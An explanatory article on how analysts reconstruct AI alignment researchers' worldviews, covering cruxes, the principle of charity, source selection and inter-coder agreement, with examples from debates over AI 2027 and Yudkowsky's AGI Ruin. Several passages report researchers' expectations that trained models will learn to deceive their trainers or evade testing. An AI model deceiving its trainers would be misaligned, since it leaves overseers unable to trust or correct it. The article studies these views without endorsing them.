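# Reconstructing AI alignment researchers' worldviews from their writing: methods, reliability and distortion

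## What it means to reconstruct a researcher's worldview

AI alignment researchers try to make artificial intelligence systems behave as people want. They disagree about how soon AI systems will outdo people at most tasks, whether such systems would deceive those who train them, and which lines of research would help if they did. They argue these points in papers, blog posts, podcasts and interviews, but few have written down everything they believe in one place. To reconstruct a researcher's worldview, an analyst collects what the researcher has written and said, and works out from it what they believe and why.

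People reconstruct researchers' worldviews for practical reasons. A researcher choosing a project wants to know which assumptions it depends on and who rejects them. A 2019 diagram of the field's key hypotheses was meant to help colleagues find and discuss their differences. A funder making two grants wants to know whether one false assumption would cause both projects to fail. Newcomers find one person writing about decision theory and another training language models to summarise text, both called alignment research, and it helps them to learn what each thinks will go wrong.

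Another argument comes from public policy. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) argue that the remedy for a dispute depends on its source. People who differ over facts can collect data, people who differ over causes can devise a test, and people who use a word differently can translate. More information does little for people who differ over values, and they may have to bargain. Koçak and colleagues think such a diagnosis can also help undecided onlookers, even if the disputants never change their minds.

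### Worldviews, premises and cruxes

A worldview is the connected set of beliefs, forecasts, definitions and values that a researcher uses to reach conclusions about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, give a similar list that includes vocabulary and ways of interpreting evidence, and add that the parts reinforce one another. The connections matter because a list of someone's opinions doesn't show which ones depend on others. A reconstruction is an analyst's statement of a worldview, based on what the person who holds it (the subject) wrote or said.

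The smallest part of a reconstruction is the premise, a claim that supports a conclusion. Koçak and colleagues sort premises into five types, illustrated here with invented examples. "Current models sometimes mislead their testers" is a factual premise, and "models will do most AI research by 2035" is a forecast. "Rewarding a model for pleasing people teaches it to flatter" is causal. "Only an intentional falsehood counts as a lie" is definitional, and "safety is well worth a ten-year delay" is evaluative.

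A premise is implicit if the subject never stated it and the analyst inferred it. Koçak and colleagues give an example from a podcast interview with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who holds that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people. Yampolskiy compared such a guarantee to writing the most complex software ever without a single bug and keeping it that way for a century or more. His argument also depends on the claim that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely, which he didn't state and the analysis added. Few people would object to this addition, but many gaps in an argument can be filled in several ways, and then what the subject appears to believe depends on which one the analyst chooses.

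Some premises matter more than others. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, teaches people to look for cruxes, which are beliefs they could not give up without also giving up another belief. In its example, someone thinks middle school students should wear uniforms because uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge one another by their clothes. If that person would stop supporting uniforms after learning that they have no such effect, the belief in the effect is a crux. More generally, a crux is a question whose answer would change someone's mind about a larger question. Not every premise is a crux. CFAR notes that someone may have eight supporting reasons, any five of which would be enough, and so could drop any one of them without changing position.

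An analyst who names a crux is therefore making a claim about what the subject *would* think if something were different. An essay gives its author's reasons, but it seldom gives the conclusion the author would reach if one of those reasons turned out to be wrong. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) defines a language model's crux as a sub-question on which its repeated answers disagree, and whose answer could have changed the conclusion. Finding a crux by this definition requires comparing repeated answers, and an analyst cannot rerun a human subject to get them. CFAR advises asking the person, because people know the structure of their own beliefs better than anyone guessing from outside.

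### Shared conclusions and shared words

A reconstruction has to include reasons because conclusions alone can mislead. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in Asterisk in November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with Daniel Kokotajlo and two co-authors of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and soon far surpass people, that "strong AGI" would probably not arrive before 2029. They defined strong AGI as systems able to do virtually everything people do, only faster and cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor expected this because they thought building such systems would take a long feedback loop with the real world. Kokotajlo and his co-authors agreed "only barely", since their median dates at the time were 2030, 2033 and 2035. An analyst who asked only whether strong AGI would come before 2029 would have put all of them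 in one camp.

The reverse also happens: people who agree on the facts can come to different conclusions because they define a word differently. Take a chatbot that gets historical dates wrong. Is it misaligned? Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish several concepts that go by the name of alignment. Under the one they call Task Reliability, a system is misaligned insofar as its outputs fall short of the most competent ones, so the chatbot is misaligned. Under Takeover Avoidance, a system is misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the world, and a wrong date is merely a mistake. (Their remaining concept, Social Judiciousness, concerns whether a system worsens undesirable trends in society, so the answer would depend on who relies on the dates.)

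Philosophers call a dispute verbal when it arises from a difference over the meaning of a word. In *Verbal Disputes*, Chalmers regards merely verbal disputes as obstacles and counts it as progress to get past one, whether people then find that they agree or find a clearer disagreement. Disputes over the word "alignment" often also involve a substantive disagreement, which an analyst would miss by only working out what each researcher means by the word. Jha and colleagues point out that a researcher worried about misinformation may welcome work that stops models from making things up, while one worried about takeover may object to the same work because it makes the models more competent.

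### What people write and what they believe

An expressed view is what the subject said in a given text, and a held view is what the subject believes. Analysts usually want the held view but have only the expressed one. Koçak and colleagues state that they analyse expressed reasoning, which need not match the private reasoning behind an opinion.

Even in honest scientific work, what researchers publish can differ from what they believe. *Scientific conclusions need not be accurate, justified, or believed by their authors* (Dang and Bright, 2021) gives the example of the physicist William Henry Bragg. Between 1907 and 1912, Bragg argued in print that X-rays and gamma rays consist of particles, each a positive and a negative charge bound together. In 1908 he wrote in *Nature* of "experimental proof" that gamma rays were material. Two years later, in a private letter to the physicist Arnold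 Sommerfeld, he wrote that his theory seemed "the best model to be devised at present", and that he had no right to claim more. Anyone who read only his published articles would have thought he believed the theory more firmly than he did.

Dang and Bright do not think Bragg did anything wrong. In their view, science works better when people develop and defend ideas that the evidence does not yet favour, so authors need not believe their papers' conclusions. They hold advice to policy-makers to a different standard. If they are right, a research paper and a statement to a legislature by the same person deserve different weight as evidence of what that person believes. It is less clear how much weight to give blog posts, which alignment researchers write in large numbers. Bragg's private letter is not conclusive either, since he was writing to an eminent colleague and may have been modest out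 of tact.

### Reliability and validity

A method of reconstruction is unreliable if it produces a different result when the same person repeats it or another person uses it. It lacks validity if the result is not true of the researcher.

Suppose two coders, people who label texts with categories, read forty posts by one researcher and mark each post that predicts catastrophe. The researcher often writes "doom by default", meaning that catastrophe would follow if nobody did any more safety work, and expects people to do plenty of it. Both coders think the phrase means that catastrophe is more likely than not. They agree on all forty posts, but they are wrong about every post they marked because of that phrase.

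Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, a survey of ways to measure agreement between coders, treat reliability as a precondition for showing validity. If coders disagree, either some of them are wrong or the categories do not suit the texts. But coders can also agree and still be wrong, because they can share a prejudice. That seems a real risk in a small field with its own jargon, where the coders may well have learned the vocabulary from the same few blogs. Two runs of the same language model could likewise agree because they share the same biases.

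### Five distortions

It helps to name the ways a reconstruction can go wrong. Suppose a researcher called Vera writes: "AI companies will race, and companies that race cut back on testing, so I suspect we will see a serious accident before 2040." An analyst could distort this in at least five ways.

1. Omitting a premise: "Vera expects an accident because AI companies will race." The link through testing has gone, and with it the place where a critic might disagree.
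2. Inserting a premise: "Vera thinks companies will race because governments are too weak to stop them." She did not mention governments.
3. Removing a hedge: "Vera predicts a serious AI accident before 2040." She only suspected one.
4. Making scattered remarks more coherent than they were: "Vera's theory of institutional failure", which the analyst has assembled from this sentence, an old joke on a podcast and a footnote about banks.
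5. Answering a question the subject never asked: "Vera's probability of human extinction: high", entered because the analyst's table had a column for it.

The last two have a long history outside AI. In *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas* (1969), Skinner warned that researchers' expectations can turn the history of ideas into mythology. Asard recounts in *Quentin Skinner and His Critics* that Skinner complained of historians who expect every classic writer to have a doctrine on each standard topic. They treat incidental remarks as doctrine or criticize the writer for having none. Others find a system where the writer had none, for instance by assuming that Edmund Burke never changed his mind and reading a lifetime of his work as one body of thought. Skinner called the result a history of "thoughts which no one ever actually succeeded in thinking".

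Alignment researchers can change their minds within months. When *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2028, and his two co-authors' was 2031. By the time of their joint statement in *Asterisk* seven months later, all three had pushed their dates back by two to four years. An analyst who merged texts from both months would describe a position that none of them held at either time. Readers could also mistake the year in the title *AI 2027* for a median forecast, when all three considered it plausible but earlier than their medians.

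Analysts sometimes have good reason to assume coherence. Koçak and colleagues assume that a speaker intends to be coherent, because otherwise they would have no basis for inferring the premises the speaker leaves out. Some subjects also insist that their views are coherent. Narayanan and Kapoor say this of both their own worldview and that of *AI 2027*, and warn that mixing the two risks an inconsistent hodgepodge. Analysts of living researchers have an advantage over historians because they can ask their subjects directly.

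In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander and his colleagues on *AI 2027* set out six theses from Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay and argued against them. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that the response mostly talked past them. Alexander treated recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, as a crux. Narayanan and Kapoor do not, because they think the main obstacles lie outside the systems, where better technical design cannot remove them. They had also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections. Alexander objected that nothing in evolution would have pushed human forecasting to its limit, but their essay had a section denying that biology fixes human ability, which they take to include tools and training. The *AI 2027* camp also repeatedly asked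 them to describe 2035 or 2045, a kind of forecast they consider meaningful only within that camp's worldview.

This is one side's account, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they could have been much more explicit about self-improvement. Several of the six theses also look accurate. One is that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible", and Narayanan and Kapoor do call it incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. Another is that control without alignment is enough to mitigate the risk, and they write that such control does not seem particularly hard to achieve. Their critics seem to have got these conclusions about right but, if the complaint is fair, left out the reasoning that led to them.

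### The steps of the work

An analyst starts by choosing which texts count as evidence and filling in what they leave unsaid, often using the principle of charity, which means interpreting speakers so that what they say is largely reasonable or true. Coders then label passages using a codebook, a written list of categories with rules for applying them, and compare their labels. Language models can extract conclusions and premises from more text than a person has time to read. An interviewer can ask willing subjects what would change their minds. In structured elicitation, the analyst asks every subject the same defined questions, often requesting probabilities. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find what would settle their dispute. All of these methods depend on framing, the analyst's choice of questions, categories, time horizon and camps before any answer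 comes in. An analyst can examine how far that choice produced the disagreements. In subject review, the analyst asks subjects to correct the draft before publication. Someone can also test the result, for example with an ideological Turing test, which checks whether a person can state an opposing view so well that its holders mistake the author for one of their own.

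## Selecting texts and supplying what they leave unsaid

A researcher who has worked on AI alignment for ten years may have produced twenty papers, a few hundred blog posts, thousands of comments and several days of podcast recordings. Few analysts go through all of it. An analyst who reads only the papers may attribute very different views to the researcher than one who listens only to the podcasts.

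### Choosing the texts

Every statement needs a date, preferably when the person wrote or said it. A paper may appear a year after its authors settled on its argument, and a blogger may edit a post long after publishing it. Some researchers have also reversed their views. As a young man, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, believed that a superintelligence would work out what is right and do it. For the past two decades he has argued that a superintelligence could easily destroy humanity, and in a series of blog posts in 2008 he explained why he gave up his earlier view. An analyst who found only his earliest writing would attribute to him nearly the opposite of what he has argued since.

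Most people change their minds less publicly. A researcher who stops mentioning a claim may have dropped it, or may think it too obvious to repeat. In that case, the analyst can write "in 2021 she held that..." and use the present tense only for claims she has made recently.

It also helps to analyze each topic separately. Political scientists who can't interview a head of state sometimes use operational code analysis, a method of inferring leaders' beliefs from the verbs in their public statements. Dyson and Parent (2017), in *The operational code approach to profiling political leaders*, applied it to Vladimir Putin. They collected all his public statements on thirteen foreign policy topics from his first day as acting president to the end of 2016, more than a million words, and sorted them by year to look for changes. On a scale from −1 for the most hostile picture of other actors to +1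 for the friendliest, Putin scored 0.48, the same as the average for eleven leaders of mainstream states. Five leaders of rogue states averaged 0.15. On terrorism, however, Putin was extremely aggressive, which an overall score alone would have hidden. An alignment researcher may likewise be optimistic about controlling the next generation of models and pessimistic about the one after that, and the label "optimist" would describe only the first view.

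How carefully people chose their words matters too. Essayists have usually revised their work and shown a draft to colleagues, though they are also trying to persuade. On a podcast the host picks the questions, and a guest with ten seconds to answer may accept a framing they would have rejected in writing. Comments are even harder to use, because commenters often grant an assumption for the sake of argument. For example, someone who writes "even if models were honest, we would still have this problem" is not claiming that models are honest.

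Interview remarks are worth keeping because a good interviewer keeps asking why, and sometimes gets a reason that the guest had never thought to write down. When a remark conflicts with an essay from about the same time, the analyst should normally follow the essay and treat the remark as a reason to look further, though a remark that the guest repeats on four podcasts probably wasn't a slip.

A co-authored text shows what each author was willing to sign. Kokotajlo and his co-authors added a note that they accepted one claim in their joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor "only barely", but most joint texts have no such notes. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. People who put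 that risk at 1% and people who put it at 50% could both sign it. Before attributing a striking claim in a ten-author paper to one of its authors, an analyst should therefore look for it in something that person wrote alone.

Employers also affect what researchers publish. A company may review its staff's papers and posts before they appear, and outsiders can't see what it removed. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the demand. Until then, an analyst could easily have mistaken a former employee's silence about the company for approval. Criticism of one's own employer is better evidence of belief than praise, since the critic had a reason to keep quiet.

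### Public statements and private beliefs

None of this establishes whether people believe what they say in public. Dyson and Parent assume that people's words are related to their thoughts, and their thoughts to their actions. To illustrate their coding, they score Putin's remark "We are using force against the bandits, not the people" at −3, the most hostile value available. Their software would give the remark the same score whether or not he meant it.

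Testing the assumption requires a record of what someone said in private. Saddam Hussein had many of his meetings taped, and US forces found the recordings after invading Iraq in 2003. His private talk about foreign affairs was about as hostile as his speeches. The main difference was that he qualified his statements more in private. The physicist William Henry Bragg also sounded surer of his theory in print than in his private letter. If this pattern is common, published texts are a better guide to which side people are on than to how sure they are. But these are only two cases, and a dictator and a physicist have different reasons for sounding certain.

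Katagiri and Min studied more than 18,000 documents from the Berlin Crisis of 1958–63, when the Soviet Union was pressing the Western powers to leave West Berlin. They asked what had changed the White House's view of Soviet resolve. Private statements were clearer signals than public ones and had more effect, and material actions had more effect than either. The study measured what American officials came to believe, so it doesn't show that the private statements were sincere. Still, it gives analysts a reason to look at what researchers do as well as what they write. For example, quitting a well-paid job over safety is hard to fake, although people quit for more than one reason.

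Private messages between AI researchers rarely become public, but a few have come out because of lawsuits. In December 2015 Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman announced OpenAI in a post, writing that they would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work. Three weeks later Sutskever wrote to Elon Musk that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI, and that "it's totally OK to not share the science". OpenAI published the email in 2024, during its dispute with Musk. The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, since one was about the present and the other about later. But an analyst who had only the announcement would have reported Sutskever's public statement correctly and missed a belief that mattered a great deal to OpenAI's later conduct.

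### How often scholars misreport what they cite

An analyst can also choose the right text but misreport it. The best figures on this come from medicine. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies in which researchers had checked a total of 32,074 quotations against their sources. A quotation here is any claim supported by a reference, including a paraphrase. Baethge and Jergas estimated that 16.9% of quotations were wrong in some respect and that 8.0% contained a major error, which usually means that the source did not support the claim at all. They found no improvement since the 1980s.

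Ten years earlier, the same two researchers had estimated in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) that 25.4% of quotations were wrong. That figure is much higher mostly because many of the original studies divided the number of errors by the number of references, although authors often cite the same reference several times. When Baethge and Jergas went back to the 28 older studies and estimated the number of quotations instead, they got 17.0%. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles*, corrected for the same problem in a smaller set of 15 studies and got 14.5%.

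These rates can't safely be applied to alignment research. They vary widely even within medicine, where Baethge and Jergas expect a new study to find an error rate anywhere from 5% to 46%. The errors also tend to be ones that a careful reader can identify by opening the source. In one case, an author cited a paper for the claim that alcohol raises the risk of oesophageal cancer, but the paper was entirely about treatment. It is harder to check whether a blogger has fairly summarised somebody's views on deception.

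Mogull's examples of minor errors are more useful to an analyst of worldviews than his error rate. One author wrote that researchers had found no association between serum retinol, a form of vitamin A in the blood, and later cancer, when they had looked only at breast cancer. Mogull counts such generalisations as minor because they don't change the main point, but in a reconstruction they could. If a researcher writes that models trained by reinforcement learning on long tasks will probably learn to deceive, and the analyst writes that she expects AI to deceive, the analyst makes her seem to disagree with people who build other kinds of AI.

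Many of the studies also counted secondary quotations as errors. In a secondary quotation, an author cites a review for a claim that the review took from another source. Baethge and Jergas put the share of these at 5.3%. The equivalent in alignment is learning what Yudkowsky thinks from a critic's summary of him. Such summaries are useful for finding the original, but an analyst who relies on one repeats its mistakes.

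### The principle of charity

Even an accurate quotation rarely contains a whole argument. An analyst who fills in the rest has to assume something about how the speaker thinks, and philosophers of language have disagreed for decades about what to assume.

Siantonas (2023), in a thesis on how people interpret one another, traces the principle of charity to a 1959 paper by N. L. Wilson. Wilson imagined a man called Charles who makes five statements about somebody he calls Caesar. Four of them are true of Julius Caesar, for instance that he conquered Gaul. The fifth, that he was married to Boudica, is true only of someone else. Wilson took Charles to mean the person who would make the most statements true.

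W. V. O. Quine gave charity a different justification in *Word and Object* (1960). He imagined a linguist translating a language that no outsider knows. If her translations have the speakers constantly contradicting themselves, she should suspect the translations. "One's interlocutor's silliness, beyond a certain point, is less likely than bad translation", he wrote. Siantonas compares this with David Hume's argument that false testimony is always likelier than a miracle. Quine was mostly thinking of logical words such as "not" and "and", but he also thought it desirable to avoid attributing absurd or exotic beliefs to speakers.

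Alignment researchers hold some beliefs that outsiders find very exotic. In *Time* in March 2023, Yudkowsky wrote that if anyone built a superhumanly smart AI under anything like current conditions, the most likely result was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". A reader who avoided attributing exotic beliefs might take this for hyperbole, though Yudkowsky presumably wrote "literally" to prevent that. A defender of Quine can reply that Quine was only comparing the probability that an author holds an exotic belief with the probability that the reader has misunderstood. The second probability falls each time an author repeats a startling claim and rejects a milder version of it. Yudkowsky has done this for years, so the literal reading is now much more probable.

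In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1974) went further and argued that interpreters have no choice but to be charitable. They can't work out what people mean without knowing a good deal about what those people believe, and they can't find out what people believe without understanding what they say. Davidson's solution was to start by assuming that people are right about most things. In his example, a friend watches a ketch sail past and says, "Look at that handsome yawl." (Both boats have two masts, but the smaller mast stands in a different place.) The friend may be mistaken, but if he has good eyesight and a clear view, he more likely uses "yawl" differently from the listener.

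This is good advice for a field whose members use "alignment" in several senses. A researcher who calls an error-prone chatbot well aligned has probably noticed the errors and means only that the chatbot isn't trying to do harm.

Davidson says that the interpreter matches a speaker's sentences with what is true "in our own opinion", meaning the interpreter's. This is awkward because two analysts who disagree about AI can both read the same essay charitably and attribute different views to its author, each close to the analyst's own. Davidson answers that his method leaves room for errors the interpreter can explain, and that people need a foundation of agreement before they can disagree about anything. This seems right about background beliefs. An analyst and a subject could hardly argue about what training does unless both accepted that companies train models on large amounts of data. But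 his answer helps much less with the contested claim itself, where the analyst's own opinion should stay out.

Siantonas recounts that Davidson also doubted whether anyone had ever really believed that the earth is flat, since a person so wrong about the earth might not be talking about the earth at all. Siantonas points out that Aristotle argued against philosophers who did believe it, and that it is surely more charitable to Aristotle to accept that his opponents existed. Analysts of a dispute can likewise be charitable to one side at the other's expense. If they soften Yudkowsky's predictions to make him sound reasonable, they make his critics look foolish, because the critics seem to have spent years attacking a view that nobody holds.

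The teaching notes *Davidson on Truth, Meaning, and Conceptual Schemes* raise a more general objection, that Davidson confuses whether we have reason to think a community speaks a language with whether it does speak one. Analysts can make a similar mistake on a smaller scale if they conclude that a researcher's position is incoherent because they can't make sense of it, when they may not have read enough.

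### Grandy's alternative and Skinner's warning

Under the principle of humanity, which Richard Grandy proposed in 1973, an interpreter attributes to people the beliefs the interpreter would have had in their place, whether or not those beliefs are true. In Grandy's best-known example, as Siantonas retells it, Paul arrives at a party, looks at a man drinking a martini and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." The man is not a philosopher, but a philosopher is drinking a martini in the garden, where Paul can't see him. Paul clearly meant the man in front of him and was wrong about him, but an interpreter who wanted to make as many of Paul's statements true as possible would have to say that he meant the man in the garden.

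Grandy's principle is the better one for old texts. Suppose that in the spring of 2016 a researcher wrote that the first dangerous AI would learn by playing games against itself, and hardly mentioned language. That March, AlphaGo, a program trained partly by playing against itself, had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world. Plenty of people in her place would have expected more of the same. An analyst can report that she expected it and that the expectation was reasonable then, instead of trying to make her right by stretching "games" to cover predicting the next word of a text.

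One objection to Grandy's principle is that the analyst may be a poor model of the subject. Someone who has never worried about AI may imagine not worrying in Yudkowsky's place either. The principle can also lead analysts to explain people's views by their jobs, as in "she works at an AI company, so of course she thinks that the risk is manageable." That explains why she might want to believe it but leaves out the reasons she would give. Analysts can partly address both problems by learning more about the researcher's situation. If they know what she had read and which experiments she had run by the time she wrote, they have less to imagine.

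Siantonas concludes from this history that interpreters understand people best by assuming that their beliefs are well founded, rather than that they are true. An analyst supplying an unstated premise would therefore look for one that the subject had good reason to accept at the time.

Charity and humanity both push analysts to make a person's views look tidy, a tendency Quentin Skinner warned historians about. He also wrote in his 1969 essay that historians should not attribute to anyone a meaning that the person could never have been brought to accept as a correct description of what they meant. Critics can object that people are not always the best judges of their own reasoning and may deny a premise they plainly rely on. Skinner's rule allows for some of this because it excludes only what the person could never have accepted, even after discussion, and an analyst can have that discussion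 with a living researcher.

The political theorist Mark Bevir has defended a presumption of coherence against critics of this kind. He thinks historians should presume that a person's beliefs are consistent until the evidence requires them to give this up. In practice he and Skinner may not be far apart, since Skinner's main complaint was about historians who never gave it up. But it is hard to know when to give it up. Suppose a researcher writes in one post that no test can catch a deceptive model, and in another that companies should publish test results before every release. The analyst could reconcile them by adding that she thinks tests catch other dangers. That is quite plausible, but she may also have written the posts three years apart and never compared them. Without evidence for the added premise, the analyst should report both statements and say that the connection is a guess.

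### The strongest version and the author's own

Many alignment researchers encourage one another to "steelman", which means to answer the strongest version of an argument, including improvements its author never made. Whether an analyst should do this depends on what the reconstruction is for. It helps someone deciding how dangerous AI is, who wants the best argument available, whoever thought of it. But predicting how a researcher will react to a new proposal, or finding out why two researchers disagree, requires the argument as its author holds it, including the weak steps. If the analyst repairs a weak step, readers can no longer see what critics objected to.

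In *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* (2013), the philosopher Daniel Dennett offered critics a set of rules adapted from the game theorist Anatol Rapoport. Critics should first restate the other person's position so clearly and fairly that the person says, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way." They should then list the points on which they agree, especially any that are not widely accepted, and after that mention what they have learned from the other person. They may criticize only after completing these steps.

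The rules' list of agreements helps an analyst by bringing out shared premises that neither side would otherwise state. But when subjects wish they had thought of the analyst's version themselves, the analyst has added something. A better wording does no harm, but if the analyst has supplied a better reason, the subject may adopt it on the spot. The reconstruction is then correct about what the subject believes from that day on, but wrong about how they came to believe it.

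### One passage and two ways to complete it

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect disaster from AI. Near the start he wrote: "We need to get alignment right on the 'first critical try'". In the passage that follows he gives these premises, in paraphrase:

1. If people run an AI at a dangerous level of intelligence and it is not aligned, it kills everyone.
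2. After that, nobody gets to learn from the error and try again.
3. People can gather all sorts of information beforehand from weaker systems, whose failures they would survive.
4. People can solve quite hard problems when they get many guesses, and it is harder when a wrong guess kills everyone.

He concludes that practically all of the danger comes from this. But the third premise seems to count against this conclusion, because if people can learn from weaker systems, that might be enough. The argument needs another premise, and a reader who has only this passage could supply either of two.

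One is that weaker systems are a poor guide to dangerous ones. Some failures appear only once a system is very capable, so a method that passes every earlier test may still fail on a dangerous system. Many researchers who run experiments on current models would object to this. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, objected in a reply the same month, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, which begins with a long list of agreements. He accepted that people must get alignment right on the first critical try but expected them to learn a lot from experiments and failures before it.

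The other is that weaker systems could teach people enough, but somebody will build a dangerous one before they have learned it. An experimenter might accept this. The natural opponent here is someone who thinks governments can agree to hold back the most capable systems for decades. That person might readily grant that weaker systems are a poor guide.

The choice affects what would count as progress. A treaty might solve the problem if the problem is a lack of time, but it would only postpone the problem if weaker systems are a poor guide to stronger ones. In that case, it would help to show that some safety method keeps working as models become more capable.

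Further down the same list, Yudkowsky gives some support to both premises. He writes that many of the problems of aligning a superintelligence won't naturally appear at safe levels of capability, and that there is a time limit because progressively weaker groups will become able to build such a system. An analyst who read the whole list would not have to guess at either premise, but would still have to do some guessing about how much each contributes to his pessimism.

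Christiano's reply also shows how easily a premise can become stronger when another writer restates it. He complained that Yudkowsky often moves from the claim about the first critical try to the claim that people can't learn *anything* about alignment before it. Yudkowsky may do so elsewhere, but in this passage he says that people can learn all sorts of things, so an analyst can add at most that they won't learn enough. On that reading, the dispute is a narrower one about how much people will learn.

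### Marking the source of each claim

Readers of a reconstruction can check this kind of work only if the analyst shows which parts came from the subject. A simple rule is to give every claim one of four marks. *Quoted* means that the subject used these words. *Paraphrased* means that the subject said this in other words, in a passage that the analyst can point to. *Inferred* means that the analyst added the claim because the argument needs it. *Unknown* means that the analyst looked and found nothing that settles the matter. Applied to the passage from *AGI Ruin* alone, the marks come out like this:

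| Claim attributed to Yudkowsky, June 2022 | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "We need to get alignment right on the 'first critical try'" | Quoted | His words |
| People can learn a good deal from weaker systems beforehand | Paraphrased | He grants this in the same passage |
| What they learn will not be enough | Inferred | Without it, his conclusion doesn't follow |
| Fifty more years of work would make him hopeful | Unknown | The passage fits either answer |

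An inferred claim should come with the best alternative the analyst considered, so that a reader who prefers the alternative can see what would change. A paraphrase should keep the subject's hedges and the limits of the claim, which the writers Mogull describes lost when they turned breast cancer into cancer. Whether a claim is marked as inferred or paraphrased also depends on what the analyst has read. For example, "what they learn will not be enough" could move from inferred to paraphrased once someone finds the sentence in another essay.

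A researcher who has written a lot about deception may never have written about whether governments could enforce a treaty, and may have no opinion on it. Analysts may still be reluctant to use the last mark, because an empty cell looks like unfinished work. Filling it with a guess would repeat the mistake of the historians Skinner criticized, who attributed opinions to writers who had not expressed them.

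## Coding texts into categories and measuring agreement

To find out how many alignment researchers expect AI models to deceive the people who train them, or whether more of them expect it now than in 2020, an analyst has to answer the same question for each of several hundred texts and count the answers. Marking every claim in one essay as quoted, paraphrased, inferred or unknown doesn't help much with that. Social scientists call this kind of counting content analysis. In its classic form, people read each text and give it labels, called codes, from a list the analyst wrote beforehand.

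Coding texts into categories loses detail. For example, the code "expects deception" applies both to a researcher who is nearly certain of it and to one who thinks it slightly more likely than not. But other people can repeat the procedure and check whether they get the same result.

### From a text to a label

The analyst first decides how much text gets one label. Political scientists had to consider this carefully for the Comparative Manifesto Project, which codes what parties promise before elections. The project's handbook, *Manifesto Coding Instructions* (Volkens, 2002), explains how to choose documents, divide them up and apply the categories. Coders split a manifesto into "quasi-sentences", each of which makes roughly one statement, and assign one of 56 codes to each, according to *Coding Instructions and Dataset Description from Manifesto Text Unitization Study* (Benoit, Daubler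 and colleagues, 2011).

Dividing a text into units for coding is difficult. *Day 3*, a set of lecture slides on content analysis (Benoit, 2011), gives an example from a New Zealand party: "National supports a policy of full employment and the dignity of labour." The official answer splits this sentence into two quasi-sentences, coding the first under economic goals and the second under support for labour groups. When coders divided up a test document of well over a hundred quasi-sentences, the number they found had a standard deviation of 19. *Natural Sentences as Valid Units for Coded Political Texts* (Däubler, Benoit and Mikhaylov) defends using ordinary sentences instead, which a computer can identify automatically.

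For most questions about what someone believes, a paragraph is probably the best unit to code. A single sentence in alignment writing is often too short to label, since one like "Suppose the model is honest" means little without the sentences after it. A whole essay may deal with several questions that need separate labels, so it is often too long.

The next step is to write the codebook. For the entry "expects deception", coders might count a paragraph if its author thinks models will probably deceive their trainers, but not if the author only thinks they could, or is reporting somebody else's view. The entry would also need a rule for ambiguous phrases such as "doom by default".

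The coders then test the codebook on a small batch of texts, compare their labels, discuss the differences and rewrite the parts of the codebook that caused them. After that they need a new batch, because they already know the answers to the old one. Dönmez and Falenska (2026) used three master's students as coders for *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, a review of how computational linguists write about the social side of alignment. The students labelled fifty abstracts, discussed them, and labelled fifty more before dividing up the rest of the 790.

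In both the pilot and the main round, the coders whose agreement is being measured have to work without seeing one another's labels. Otherwise, high agreement may only mean that one coder followed another. They can settle disagreements by discussing the text or letting a third person decide, but the reported figure should come from their original labels, because after settling they agree on everything. *IdeaAMBIG* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can spot gaps in research proposals, does this properly. Two graduate-level annotators labelled the proposals separately, a senior annotator settled their disagreements, and the published agreement figures are based on the labels from before that.

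### A code for silence

A codebook question about whether an author expects deception needs a "not stated" code as well as "yes" and "no". Suppose a coder has only "yes" and "no" and picks "no" for a post about decision theory that never mentions deception. The final count then includes one more researcher who doubts that models will deceive anyone, although her post gives no view on it.

Coders may need a label for unclear texts more often than any other. Dönmez and Falenska's students recorded what each of 281 papers aimed to align AI systems with, such as safety or the norms of a particular culture. They used the label "underspecified" if the abstract didn't make this clear. This was the most common label, with 69 papers, ahead of safety with 62. Without it, the students would have had to guess the aim of about a quarter of the papers, and the totals for the other labels would have included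 those guesses.

The students read only titles and abstracts, so a paper with this label may well define its aim in the body. "Not stated" describes only the text the coder read and doesn't show that the researcher has no view. Dönmez and Falenska's label also covers both abstracts that never mention an aim and those that mention one vaguely. An analyst of worldviews should probably separate the two. If a text doesn't mention an aim, the analyst can check the author's other writing. If the author has written about the subject several times and is still vague, that is worth reporting.

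### Agreement and chance

The obvious way to measure agreement is to count how often two coders give the same label. This works badly for rare views. Suppose two coders read 100 texts, each marks a view as present in 10 of them, and they agree on 90 of the 100. Their labels must look like this:

| | Coder B: present | Coder B: absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: present** | 5 | 5 |
| **Coder A: absent** | 5 | 85 |

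Most of the agreement comes from texts that neither coder marked. Of the 15 texts that at least one of them marked, they agree on only 5. A coder who marked nothing would also have agreed with either of them on 90 texts.

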